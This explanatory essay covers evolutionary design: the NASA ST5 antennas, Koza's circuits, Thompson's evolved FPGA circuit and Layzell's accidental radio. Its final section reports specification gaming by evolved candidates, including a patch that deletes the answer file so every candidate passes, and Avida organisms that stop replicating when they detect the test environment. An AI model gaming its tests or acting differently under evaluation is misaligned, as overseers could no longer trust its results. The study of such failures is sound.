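During ST5-3-10's flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° off its axis. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that no four-armed design of this kind could provide it, because the symmetry of such an antenna prevents it from sending any signal straight along its axis.

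So the engineers changed the kind of antenna they were searching for. They allowed only one arm, and they ruled out branches because branching antennas had been hard to build precisely enough. They also rewrote the score. Each direction now had a target t and a floor b, which for most angles were 2 and 0 dBic. The penalty for a gain g was

- 0 if g is at least t
- t − g if g is between b and t
- (t − b) + 3(b − g) if g is below b.

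A gain of 1 thus adds a penalty of 1 point, but a gain of −1 adds 5. The program multiplied each penalty by a weight for its angle. In the lower frequency band, angles from 40° to 80° had ten times the weight of those nearer the axis. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, and uneven gain around the axis would make the signal fluctuate, so a penalty for that variation replaced the count of weak samples.

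NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the group designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month of the change. The software was responsible for most of this speed, but people had to work out that the symmetry was the obstacle and remove it. Mutating the old genotypes further would not have helped, because every one of them produced four arms.

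NASA approved one of the two antennas, ST5-33-142-7, and launched the satellites on 22 March 2006. The antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space, and Linden and colleagues report that it worked throughout the mission. Each satellite carried an evolved antenna and a helix. On a mock-up of the satellite, that combination was 80% efficient, compared with 38% for two helices and 93% for two evolved antennas. The contractor had designed the helix for the earlier orbit, which may explain part of the gap.

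### Why nobody would draw that shape

The antenna that flew is a single wire with several sharp bends at irregular angles, like a partly straightened paper clip. Lohn and colleagues wrote that expert designers would probably not have produced its branching predecessor. They were judging their own work, but they included experienced antenna designers, and the contractor's engineers chose something quite different for the same problem.

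The designer of a helical antenna chooses the number of turns, the width and the pitch, and knows roughly what each of them does. The bent wire has no such dimensions to adjust. The current in each segment affects the current in all the others, so moving one bend changes the gain in every direction, the polarization and the standing wave ratio together. A simulator can calculate how a given shape will perform, but there is no practical way to calculate the shape from the desired performance. Conventional design software improves a first guess, and Lohn and colleagues point out that this guess must already be close to the final design. Nobody would have started with a shape close enough to this one for that to work.

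The genotype of ST5-3-10 was just as untidy. Two rotations are enough to set the angle between one wire and the next, but the evolved program sometimes used up to a dozen in a row. The score depended only on where the wires ended up, so selection did not favor programs without the extra commands.

Evolved antennas can also look conventional. For the relay satellite TDRS-C, the same group chose a standard form, a row of crossed rods along a mast, and let the search set only the overall height and the rods' sizes and spacing. The encoding could not describe any other form, so every candidate was a row of crossed rods. The group made about 150 evolutionary runs of up to 50,000 evaluations each, then improved the results by hill climbing. One design exceeded the specifications and could replace both of the separate types of element that the mission had asked for.

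### Koza's human-competitive results

One unusual antenna could be a lucky case. John Koza tried to show that such successes were common in genetic programming, and for this he needed a standard for success. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, calls an automatically produced result human-competitive if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

- A. It was once patented, improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today.
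- B. It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new science at the time.
- C. It equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognized panel of experts.
- D. It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of how it came about.
- E. It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better over time.
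- F. It equals or beats a result that counted as an achievement in its field when it was first discovered.
- G. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- H. It wins, or holds its own, in a regulated contest against people or programs written by people.

Koza counted 76 such results, 31 of which involved patents. The NASA antenna was one of the 76, and its designers claimed that it met criteria D, E and G. The standard is uneven, since a football-playing program made the list by finishing in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs, and a result can meet criterion A by reinventing something from 1917.

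A low-pass filter is a circuit that lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones. To design one, Koza's team evolved programs that build a circuit step by step from a very simple one, often just a wire. The best circuit in the first generation had a single capacitor, which leads some of the fast signal away to ground. It was a poor filter, but it was better than a plain wire and gave selection something to improve. The final circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a capacitor to ground and an inductor, a coil that resists fast signals, in the main line. The search had arrived at the design an engineer would have drawn, which met a demanding specification and infringed George Campbell's patent of 1917.

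Evolved designs often differ from patented designs that do the same job. Koza's team took six analog circuits patented in 2000 or 2001 and evolved circuits to do the same jobs. Only one of the results infringed the corresponding patent, which was Robert Irvine and Bernd Kolb's patent for a tunable filter. The others either used the inventor's principle in an arrangement that the patent didn't cover or solved the problem in an unrelated way. Six patented lens systems also led to only one infringement. Koza's explanation is that a specification usually has many solutions and a patent describes only one of them. He adds that the fitness function leaves out some of what the inventor had in mind. This can lead to new designs, but it can also be a weakness, because some of what is left out may have been important.

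The runs for the six circuits each took about 80 hours, or some 10^17 processor cycles, on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II computers. A run of almost 29 days on the same cluster produced two inventions in industrial control, for which the team received a US patent. Simulation took most of the computing time in work of this kind.

Some of the success may have come from choosing suitable problems and components. Koza says his team used the components engineers already use. For circuits these were resistors, capacitors, inductors and transistors, with the usual ways of connecting them, and for lenses they used the standard table that optical designers fill in. He argues that using the table requires knowing how people describe a lens system, but not knowing optics. This partly answers the concern, though a standard parts list is itself the product of a century of engineering. The choice of problems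 is harder to defend, because an existing patent guarantees that a solution exists, and Koza himself says the method suits problems with a clear objective and a good simulator. His list also contains only successes, so it shows that evolution can match inventors in many fields, but not how often it fails.

### Robots that spun towards the light

Koza's circuits and the NASA antennas evolved in simulators. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) ran the whole process on eight small robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors. Its task was to reach the lamp, and a built-in routine then sent it back to the edge.

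The controller had one input, which was 1 if the left sensor was brighter and 0 if it wasn't. Each motor's speed was a fixed number, plus a second number if the input was 1. The two motors therefore needed four numbers, each a whole number from −8 to 7, so there were 16^4, or 65,536, possible genotypes.

The robots ran the evolution themselves, without a central computer. Each robot tracked its virtual energy, which rose when it reached the lamp. It also regularly broadcast one of its four numbers, sometimes slightly changed, to any robot nearby. Robots with more energy broadcast more often and were less likely to accept numbers from others. All the robots started with four zeros, so at first they did not move.

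For comparison, the team wrote a controller by hand, based on a design by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. It steers left when the light is on the left and right when the light is on the right, so the robot weaves towards the lamp. Many of the evolved populations produced controllers that look much worse. Their robots always turned in the same direction, tightening or widening the circle according to the light, and reached the lamp in a series of loops. Others backed up in small arcs to correct their course, and a few drove to the lamp entirely in reverse.

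In six runs of 140 minutes each, the evolved robots ended up reaching the lamp more often than the robots with the handwritten controller. The statistical confidence in this difference was 93.5%, just below the usual 95%, so it is safer to say that evolution did at least as well.

Lehman and colleagues, including Watson, explain the looping by the number of genotypes that produce it. Spinning fills an extremely large part of the genotype space, while Braitenberg's solution needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part. The controller is simple enough to check this roughly. A robot's turning direction depends on which of its motors is faster. Of the 65,536 genotypes, about 70% make the robot turn the same way whichever sensor receives more light, and only 20% make it switch direction, half of them the wrong way for a robot driving forwards. Most of the 70% are probably bad at finding the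 lamp too, but random changes are far more likely to produce a genotype in this group, and a looping robot usually keeps looping after a mutation.

Looping also had practical advantages. The robots read their sensors slowly, so a fast swaggering robot could overshoot before it detected that the light had moved to its other side. The team therefore had to run the handwritten controller below top speed, while looping robots could go faster. Lehman and colleagues add that spinning robots were less affected by small hardware differences and less likely to get stuck in corners. The original paper offered most of these reasons only as hypotheses, and the later account gives no measurements, so their relative importance is uncertain.

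### What designers do instead

The contractor's engineers and the people who wrote the controller by hand were competent and made sensible choices. The evolved designs differ from theirs mainly because people need to understand a design while they work on it, and selection requires no such understanding.

People divide a problem into parts that they can work on separately. In a conventional antenna, the wires radiate, the phasing circuit produces the rotation and the matching network stops power from bouncing back. If too much power bounces back, an engineer knows which part to adjust. The evolved wire does all three jobs at once, which saves two components but leaves no separate part to adjust. When the orbit changed, the group revised the score and the encoding and evolved a new antenna instead of trying to modify ST5-3-10. Watson and colleagues note that most real problems do not divide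 neatly, so a designer who insists on separate parts will miss any solution that depends on the parts working together.

Symmetry and custom also reduce an engineer's work. If four arms are identical, the engineer has to describe only one, and engineers have decades of experience with how familiar shapes fail. The preference for symmetry is so strong that the NASA group built it into their own search, where it later ruled out every acceptable antenna. But this preference often leads to good designs. Campbell's ladder is as regular as anything an engineer would draw, and the search found it without any instruction to prefer regular circuits.

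Designers also avoid interactions that they cannot calculate. No one could predict how the robots' slow sensors, motor speeds, uneven hardware and collisions would combine, so the sensible choice for a designer was a controller whose path was easy to picture. Evolution needed only a count of arrivals at the lamp. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, the subject of the next section, went much further and used effects that electronic engineers work hard to suppress.

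These habits reduce performance somewhat, but they also help designs meet requirements that nobody has written down. An engineer would have hesitated to draw a branching antenna that the workshop could not build accurately. The NASA group included small manufacturing errors in its scoring but not the difficulty of making the joints, and it banned branches only after trying to build them. People accept an evolved change more easily when they can read it, as with the small circuit in Google's chips that a later section describes.

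## Circuits that used the physics around them

Koza's filters and the NASA antennas evolved in simulators, so they could exploit only the physics that somebody had programmed in. In *intrinsic evolution*, the program builds every candidate on a physical device and scores what the device does, so any property of the device or its surroundings can affect the score. The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s.

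### A chip that software can rewire

A *field-programmable gate array*, or FPGA, is a chip that a user can rewire by loading a file of bits, whereas an ordinary chip's wiring is fixed at the factory. Thompson used the Xilinx XC6216, which has 4,096 small units called cells in a 64 by 64 grid. For each cell, the bits determine which neighbours supply its inputs, what it computes from them, and what it sends north, east, south and west. A cell can also carry a signal straight across itself while it computes something else. All the connections run one way, so no setting can join two outputs and damage the chip. A genetic algorithm can therefore load any string of bits without checking it first.

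Manufacturers design FPGAs for digital logic, in which every signal is 0 or 1, but each cell is physically a group of transistors that amplifies strongly. Its output soon settles at about 0 or 5 volts, passing through all the voltages in between. Engineers follow rules that keep those intermediate voltages from affecting the result, mainly by letting a signal loop back to where it came from only at the ticks of a clock, which gives every cell time to settle.

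In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argued for dropping design rules that exist mainly to help people analyse a circuit. Their first physical example was a small circuit, without strict clocking, that used sonar to steer a robot away from walls. Thompson then applied the idea to an FPGA.

### Telling two tones apart

In Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), the circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the signal, but Thompson allowed neither. One cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, while a cell responds in under five nanoseconds. The circuit therefore had to measure a time about 200,000 times longer than the delay of its parts,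 which many people thought was impossible.

The search was limited to a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. With 18 bits per cell, the genotype had 1,800 bits, which allows about 10^542 different circuits. The population started as 50 random strings. In each generation, the best string survived unchanged and the other 49 were replaced by offspring. Parents were chosen by linear ranking, with the best string expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. Pairs crossed over at a single point with probability 0.7, and an average of 2.7 bits flipped in each child.

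That mutation rate, 2.7 flips per child, is well above the usual one. Thompson and his colleagues reasoned that only the bits that affect the score should count towards the rate, so a genotype with many idle bits can tolerate more flips. The final circuit used about a third of its cells, so on average fewer than one of the 2.7 flips fell in those cells.

To score a string, the program reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts into the input, five of each tone in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If iₜ is its reading for burst t, the fitness function was

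fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ · (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz bursts) |,

with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973.

The score measures the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. It uses the absolute value, so either tone can give the high output. Thompson wanted to allow as many kinds of solution as possible, because that makes one easier to find.

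He chose the two constants so that a circuit that connected its input directly to its output would score zero. The integrator's reading for such a circuit was about 0.7% higher on the slow tone. With equal constants, this meaningless difference raised the circuit's score above zero and created a local optimum that the search could not leave. An earlier version of the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. It failed because, like Needle, it gave no credit for small improvements.

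### From a constant output to a clean answer

Thompson kept an oscilloscope on the output and recorded what the best circuit did at various stages.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high part |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still roughly a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, but not for 10 kHz |
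| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches on the high output |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible faults |

The ripple at generation 220 was faster than the chip's logic can switch, an early sign that the cells were not behaving as logic gates. By generation 1,400, the circuit responded less tidily to the slow tone but separated the tones better. Some time before generation 2,800, the high and low outputs swapped.

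The run continued to generation 5,000 without further visible change. It included about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, or two weeks of testing, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. Thompson was busy with another project at the time, so the run took none of his working hours.

The population had become genetically similar before its scores began to rise. Most accounts of genetic algorithms treat this as premature convergence, a sign that the search is nearly over. Thompson and colleagues instead expected a converged population to keep changing through neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged, as the random-mutation hill climber did in the Royal Road experiments. When the genotype is long, these mutations can take a population genetically far from where it started.

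### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then worked out which cells the final circuit needed. He traced every path by which a signal could reach the output and removed everything else, which left about half the cells and wires. Next, a program picked cells at random and fixed each one's output at 0 or 1. If the circuit still worked as well as before, the cell stayed fixed. Some cells in one corner had effects too small for the automatic test to detect, so Thompson checked those by watching the oscilloscope for rare spikes, several minutes at a time.

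Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no path to the output. Holding the unconnected cells in the top left corner at a constant value caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Doing the same to one near the bottom right severely degraded the circuit. No other cell used that cell's result, though two signals the circuit needed passed straight through it. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

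Later tests explained part of this. The unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of timing-critical signals, and small changes in delay along those paths disturb the output much as interfering with the cells does.

How the circuit measures time is harder to explain. About 20 nanoseconds after the input goes high, all activity in the circuit stops until the input goes low again. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output is correct for the length of the pulse that just ended. Some physical trace of the pulse's length must therefore survive in the silicon while the circuit is inactive. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, mention stray capacitance, the unintended storage of charge between nearby parts, as a possibility. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable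 Hardware*, a review of the field, report that some mechanisms remained unexplained after months of analysis.

### Heat, cold and another part of the chip

The circuit's only reference for time was the natural speed of its components, which depends on temperature. During the run, the chip's case stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. It also had a wide margin in frequency. At 31.2 °C, its output was steadily high for inputs above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for inputs below 1.6 kHz.

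Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The two switching frequencies shifted enough to eliminate the margin. In the heat, the output for the fast tone dropped to 0 for a small fraction of the time. In the cold, the output for the slow tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit still distinguished the tones most of the time.

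He also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, the population contained a perfect circuit for the new region. When Thompson moved this population back to the original region, the best circuit again got worse, but another member worked perfectly. So although the population had converged, it still had enough variety that some member worked well on slightly different silicon.

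Popular retellings often get these details wrong. Many count logic gates, but the paper's figures are for cells: 4,096 on the chip, 100 available to the search and 32 that mattered. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* gives a success rate of over 50% by generation 1,400, but the fitness function compared average voltages and did not count right and wrong answers. The circuit also worked across a ten-degree range, not at only one temperature as some retellings claim.

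In the 1997 paper, Thompson tested the circuit on another region of the same chip and only raised the question of what would happen on a different chip. Later tests on a second chip found that the circuit performed worse there but did not fail completely. The most common error in accounts of the experiment is the claim that Thompson moved the circuit to a second chip and it stopped working.

### Testing on several chips at once

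The circuit worked over the range of temperatures it had been exposed to during evolution, so Thompson proposed evolving circuits under a wider range of conditions. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so this would not slow the search.

Gordon and Bentley describe how Adrian Thompson listed the conditions that affected his tone discriminator, including temperature, power supply, differences between chips, nearby electronics and position on the chip. He then continued evolving the old population on five FPGAs held at the limits of those conditions. This did not guarantee that the resulting circuits would also work at the values in between, but a degree of robustness evolved in four cases out of five.

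In a later experiment, Thompson and Paul Layzell kept the varied conditions and added a 6 MHz clock signal, which a circuit could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used the clock, and a purely digital simulation of it behaved exactly like the real one. The search had therefore produced a digital design, although neither the encoding nor the score required one. The circuit's signals still contained many brief fluctuations, and Thompson suspected that human designers would not have considered this kind of digital circuit.

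This suggests that testing under varied conditions steers the search away from the peculiarities of one chip, since an effect that differs between chips is little help to a circuit that has to work on all of them. But the experiment also introduced a clock, so it can't show how much of the change came from the varied conditions.

### The evolved radio

Layzell wanted hardware that was easier to study than FPGAs, which give researchers no choice of components and let test equipment reach only a small part of the chip. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes a circuit board into which a researcher can plug almost any component. The genotype sets a grid of electronic switches on the board, which determine how the components connect.

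Bird and Layzell reported an experiment in 2002 in which the components were ten transistors. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor and a resistor, but the board had no capacitors.

Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which almost never arise by chance. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation in preliminary runs, the search could not get started. He therefore added credit for the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise:

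fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and a otherwise.

Here a is the strength of the output and f its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken within about two milliseconds. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are f_min and f_max, and k is a constant. A steady 25 kHz signal gets 25,000k added to its strength. One that averages 20 kHz but varies between 18 and 22.5 kHz gets 0.8 × 20,000k, or 16,000k. The 60 Hz limit prevents circuits from getting this credit by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

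Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. As with Thompson's circuit, nobody could fully explain how they worked. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate. The switches probably played an active part, since they are semiconductor devices, but Layzell could measure signals only at their ends.

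Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a faint signal with a rapidly changing frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The credit for signal strength had favoured amplifiers, including amplifiers of noise. Some of these picked up a radio signal that stayed steady for the two milliseconds of sampling, which earned them credit for frequency too. The aerial was the board's printed wiring, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that a hand held near the board raised their output voltage.

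Other circuits, from earlier experiments, worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current leaked through it to ground. When Layzell simulated one of them with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, the circuit still worked, confirming the explanation.

Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Once reloaded, they worked again whether the iron was on or off, so they did not need the iron to run. But they failed if the program set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits depended on some starting condition, such as stored charge, which a tiny disturbance in the power supply could upset.

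They also concluded that anyone who simulates the evolution of a robot's senses has to decide in advance which features of the world can affect the robot. No one would have included radio waves from office computers in a simulation of an oscillator, but a physical circuit responds to them whether or not anyone planned for it. The only earlier example they knew of was a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which iron threads grew between electrodes in a chemical solution. Pask supplied more current when the device did what he wanted, and after about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone.

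The argument is sound about the outside world. A search can exploit unplanned features of a simulator, as the next section describes, but these belong to the program, and finding them doesn't give a robot a new sense.

### Why the work stopped, and how it restarted

Other groups found similar dependence on local conditions. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes oscillators evolved on FPGAs that came close to their target frequencies, but their frequencies varied with temperature and from chip to chip. They also owed their scores to aliasing, in which a fast signal sampled too rarely looks like a slower one. Bird and Layzell avoided this problem by measuring frequency with a separate hardware device.

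Soon afterwards, experiments of this kind on FPGAs nearly stopped. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) attribute this to Xilinx discontinuing the XC6200 series, the only one with a published format for its configuration files. Manufacturers kept the formats of later chips secret and often encrypted the files, so researchers no longer knew what each bit of a genotype would do.

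Other researchers have blamed the long testing times and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Whitley and colleagues call these explanations retrospective and argue that the approach never reached a dead end. The loss of the chip explains why the experiments stopped so abruptly, but not why industry showed little interest before then. A likely reason is that the evolved circuits depended on individual chips. Whitley and colleagues themselves say that evolution in simulation dominates because manufacturers need designs that work on any device.

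The work became possible again in 2015, when hobbyists and researchers decoded the format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. To check how much supposedly identical chips differ, Whitley and colleagues first loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four iCE40s. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%.

Next they evolved a population of circuits to produce a set number of pulses per second, as Thompson had done in one of his earlier experiments. The best circuit reached the maximum score within 100 generations. But the score depended only on the number of pulses, not on their spacing. The pulses were irregular, and in repeated measurements the circuit's rate was off by as much as 100 pulses per second.

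The circuit produced no output on two other chips, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz with a stronger signal. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit did not work until the chip had warmed for several minutes. This circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's, but it is only one circuit from a short run, and the tests were harsher.

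*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) went further and replicated the tone discriminator on an iCE40. It also reports over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches. Whitley and colleagues had needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate, so loading 250,000 candidates would take ten days. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, saved more than 11 hours on an experiment of that size by removing unnecessary data from the files. Faster loading doesn't shorten the tests, and 250,000 five-second tests still take two weeks on one chip.

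Whitley's 2024 dissertation, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry*, continues this work, and some researchers have replaced the chip with less conventional materials. According to *Evolution in Materio*, Harding and Miller evolved filters that relied on interactions between the molecules of a liquid crystal. EEJournal's *Designless Brain-Like Chips Created Through Artificial Evolution* describes a network of up to 100 gold particles, each 20 nanometres across and acting as a transistor. An engineer could not design a circuit for this material in the usual way, because the researchers do not know exactly how the particles connect, but evolution requires only an input, an output and a score.

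### Efficiency and its price

Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in Design Space*, proposed that conventional design methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolution might find better ones among those they miss. The tone discriminator is the best evidence. It measured milliseconds with 32 cells, no clock and no capacitors. Thompson thought it reasonable to say that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, but acknowledged that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong. He did not test the claim by giving engineers the same problem.

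This efficiency comes with a form of over-fitting, which in statistics means that a model matches the accidents of its data as well as the general pattern. The data here came from one corner of one chip in one laboratory. Bird and Layzell compare the circuits to organisms that live in unchanging surroundings and become efficient specialists. Exposing the circuits to more varied conditions makes them more general, but probably also less efficient, because the search can then use only the effects present in all of those conditions.

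Adapting the circuit to each new chip is possible but slow. Thompson's population needed 100 extra generations in its new region, or about seven hours of testing. This is acceptable for one laboratory device but not for a product that sells in the millions. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* adds that engineers can hardly verify a circuit they don't fully understand.

In some applications, the dependence on one device does no harm. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a proposal for spacecraft circuits that would evolve again whenever extreme heat or cold changed their behaviour. Gordon and Bentley report a more modest use in mobile phones. Imperfect manufacturing makes the filters in phones vary slightly, and a genetic algorithm can correct each filter after it has been made, using settings that would be wrong for another. This lets the manufacturer use cheaper parts and discard fewer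 filters.

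## When a design meets the score and misses the aim

Layzell wanted oscillators, but some of his circuits earned high scores by acting as radio receivers. A fitness function is *misspecified* if it gives high scores to designs its author did not want. Many of the best-known examples come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, who think misspecification is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises its users.

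An unwanted design can win even when the score is well chosen, if the simulator returns false measurements or the tests contain a pattern that makes the task much easier than it looks.

### Scores that left something out

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to drive their joints. To get walkers, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The first runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted and travelled farther.

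When a rigid tower topples without sliding, its centre lands half its height away from where it started. A 6-metre tower moves 3 metres in the ten seconds, for a score of 0.3 metres per second, and a 12-metre tower scores 0.6. Any extra height raises the score, and a single mutation can add height by lengthening a block. But walking needs several joints that push in the right order, and most partial versions of it cover no distance.

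Sims fixed this by letting every creature collapse before the test began. The simulator ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then measured its speed. Later runs produced creatures that crawled, hopped and shuffled.

Peter Krcah, who built on this work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jump. He first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it also produced tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air.

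Lehman and colleagues report no third version of the score. Sims had measured the height of the lowest part. That measure would probably have excluded both tricks, because a standing tower or a tumbling pole nearly always has some part close to the ground.

GenProg, a system that evolves patches for faulty programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) lists some of its odder results. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In a small web server, attackers could exploit a fault in the code that receives data from visitors. The five tests covered other functions, such as fetching a page, so GenProg could remove the receiving code without failing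 them. The remedy in both cases was to write more tests. For the web server, adding a sixth was enough to produce a good patch.

Another set of tests compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to every candidate in the population, though they were all still broken. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the candidates could alter the file used to score them. The people running such a search have to store the answers where the candidates cannot access them.

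The evolved lens system in the collection met its formal specification and performed twice as well as the two best families of designs from an earlier search by a different method, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. The specification lacked a limit on thickness that no optical designer would have thought to state to another. Lehman and colleagues mention no repair, though adding that limit would be the obvious one. Marc Schoenauer's team had the same problem when they inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. They used a standard geophysics score, but the best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that an expert dismissed at once.

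### Errors in the simulator

Sims also evolved swimmers, and scoring them by speed was reasonable, but the simulated physics was flawed. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step. This is accurate enough for slow movement, but errors build up quickly when a part moves fast.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how large the errors in Euler's method can be. The energy should stay constant, but each step of length h multiplies it by 1 + (ωh)², where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. If ωh is 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step and nearly triples in 100 steps. If the weight oscillates five times as fast, the energy grows by 25% per step and passes nine times its starting value in ten steps. Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very rapidly, and the energy this created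 drove them through the water at impossible speeds. He corrected the simulator, and the published version used a more accurate method that shortened its steps whenever the estimated error was too large.

Nick Cheney's team met a related problem with soft robots built from small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved that had only a few cells and sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back up, and they vibrated across the floor. The team raised the minimum size, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the simulator set the time step.

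In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve the control software for a brake that stops aircraft landing on a ship. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on them. A good score required a quick stop with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

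They worked by producing a force too large for the program to store. If a program keeps a number in 16 bits, for instance, the largest value it can hold is 65,535, and adding 1 gives 0. Feldt's simulator recorded an enormous force as zero, so it calculated that the pilot felt nothing. Rejecting any number outside the permitted range would prevent this, though the collection doesn't record what Feldt did. The experience led him to propose using evolution to find faults in software, and his papers became early contributions to search-based software engineering.

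The Q\*bert case is harder to classify. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks to play Atari games, using the points earned as the score. In each generation, they tested 798 randomly altered copies of a network with 1.7 million adjustable numbers, then moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. In Q\*bert, a player hops around a pyramid of platforms to complete a level. One evolved network completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, the second level never started, and the points climbed to nearly a million. The previous record for such programs was about 24,000.

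That network did not exploit the fault reliably. It scored low in 22 of its 30 evaluation games, and the other two training runs with the same settings averaged about 17,000 and 5,000 points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had no reason to repair anything, and they listed the discovery among their contributions. The network succeeded if the aim was to earn points, and failed only if the aim was to play as the game's makers intended, which the score did not measure.

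### Patterns in the tests

Tests that are too regular can reward the wrong skill even when the score and the simulator are both sound. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn which foods are poisonous. They changed the poisonous foods at random so that each network would have to learn from the rewards and punishments that followed eating. Lehman and colleagues report that some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their visual input.

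The food and the poison had been alternating, so a network could eat an item, skip the next one after a reward, and continue this way without identifying anything. With strict alternation, this rule makes at most one mistake, at the start. The repair was to present the items in random order, as in the published experiment (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*). Each simulated day in that experiment had four items, two of them poisonous. Over all possible orders, the old rule is right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

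In Avida, Charles Ofria removed any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent in a separate test environment. Organisms then evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received that environment's inputs, which let them avoid removal.

### Why the loophole often comes first

Selection depends only on the score, so two designs with equal scores are equally likely to be selected, however different they are in other ways. Which design spreads then depends largely on which appears first through mutation.

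Suppose a repair system starts with a sorting program that returns its input unchanged. One random edit in 200 makes the program return nothing, while a correct repair needs two particular edits together, which happens once in 40,000 tries. If the only test is whether the output is in order, both programs pass. The program that returns nothing appears first with probability 200/201, or 99.5%. The search then stops because no tests fail.

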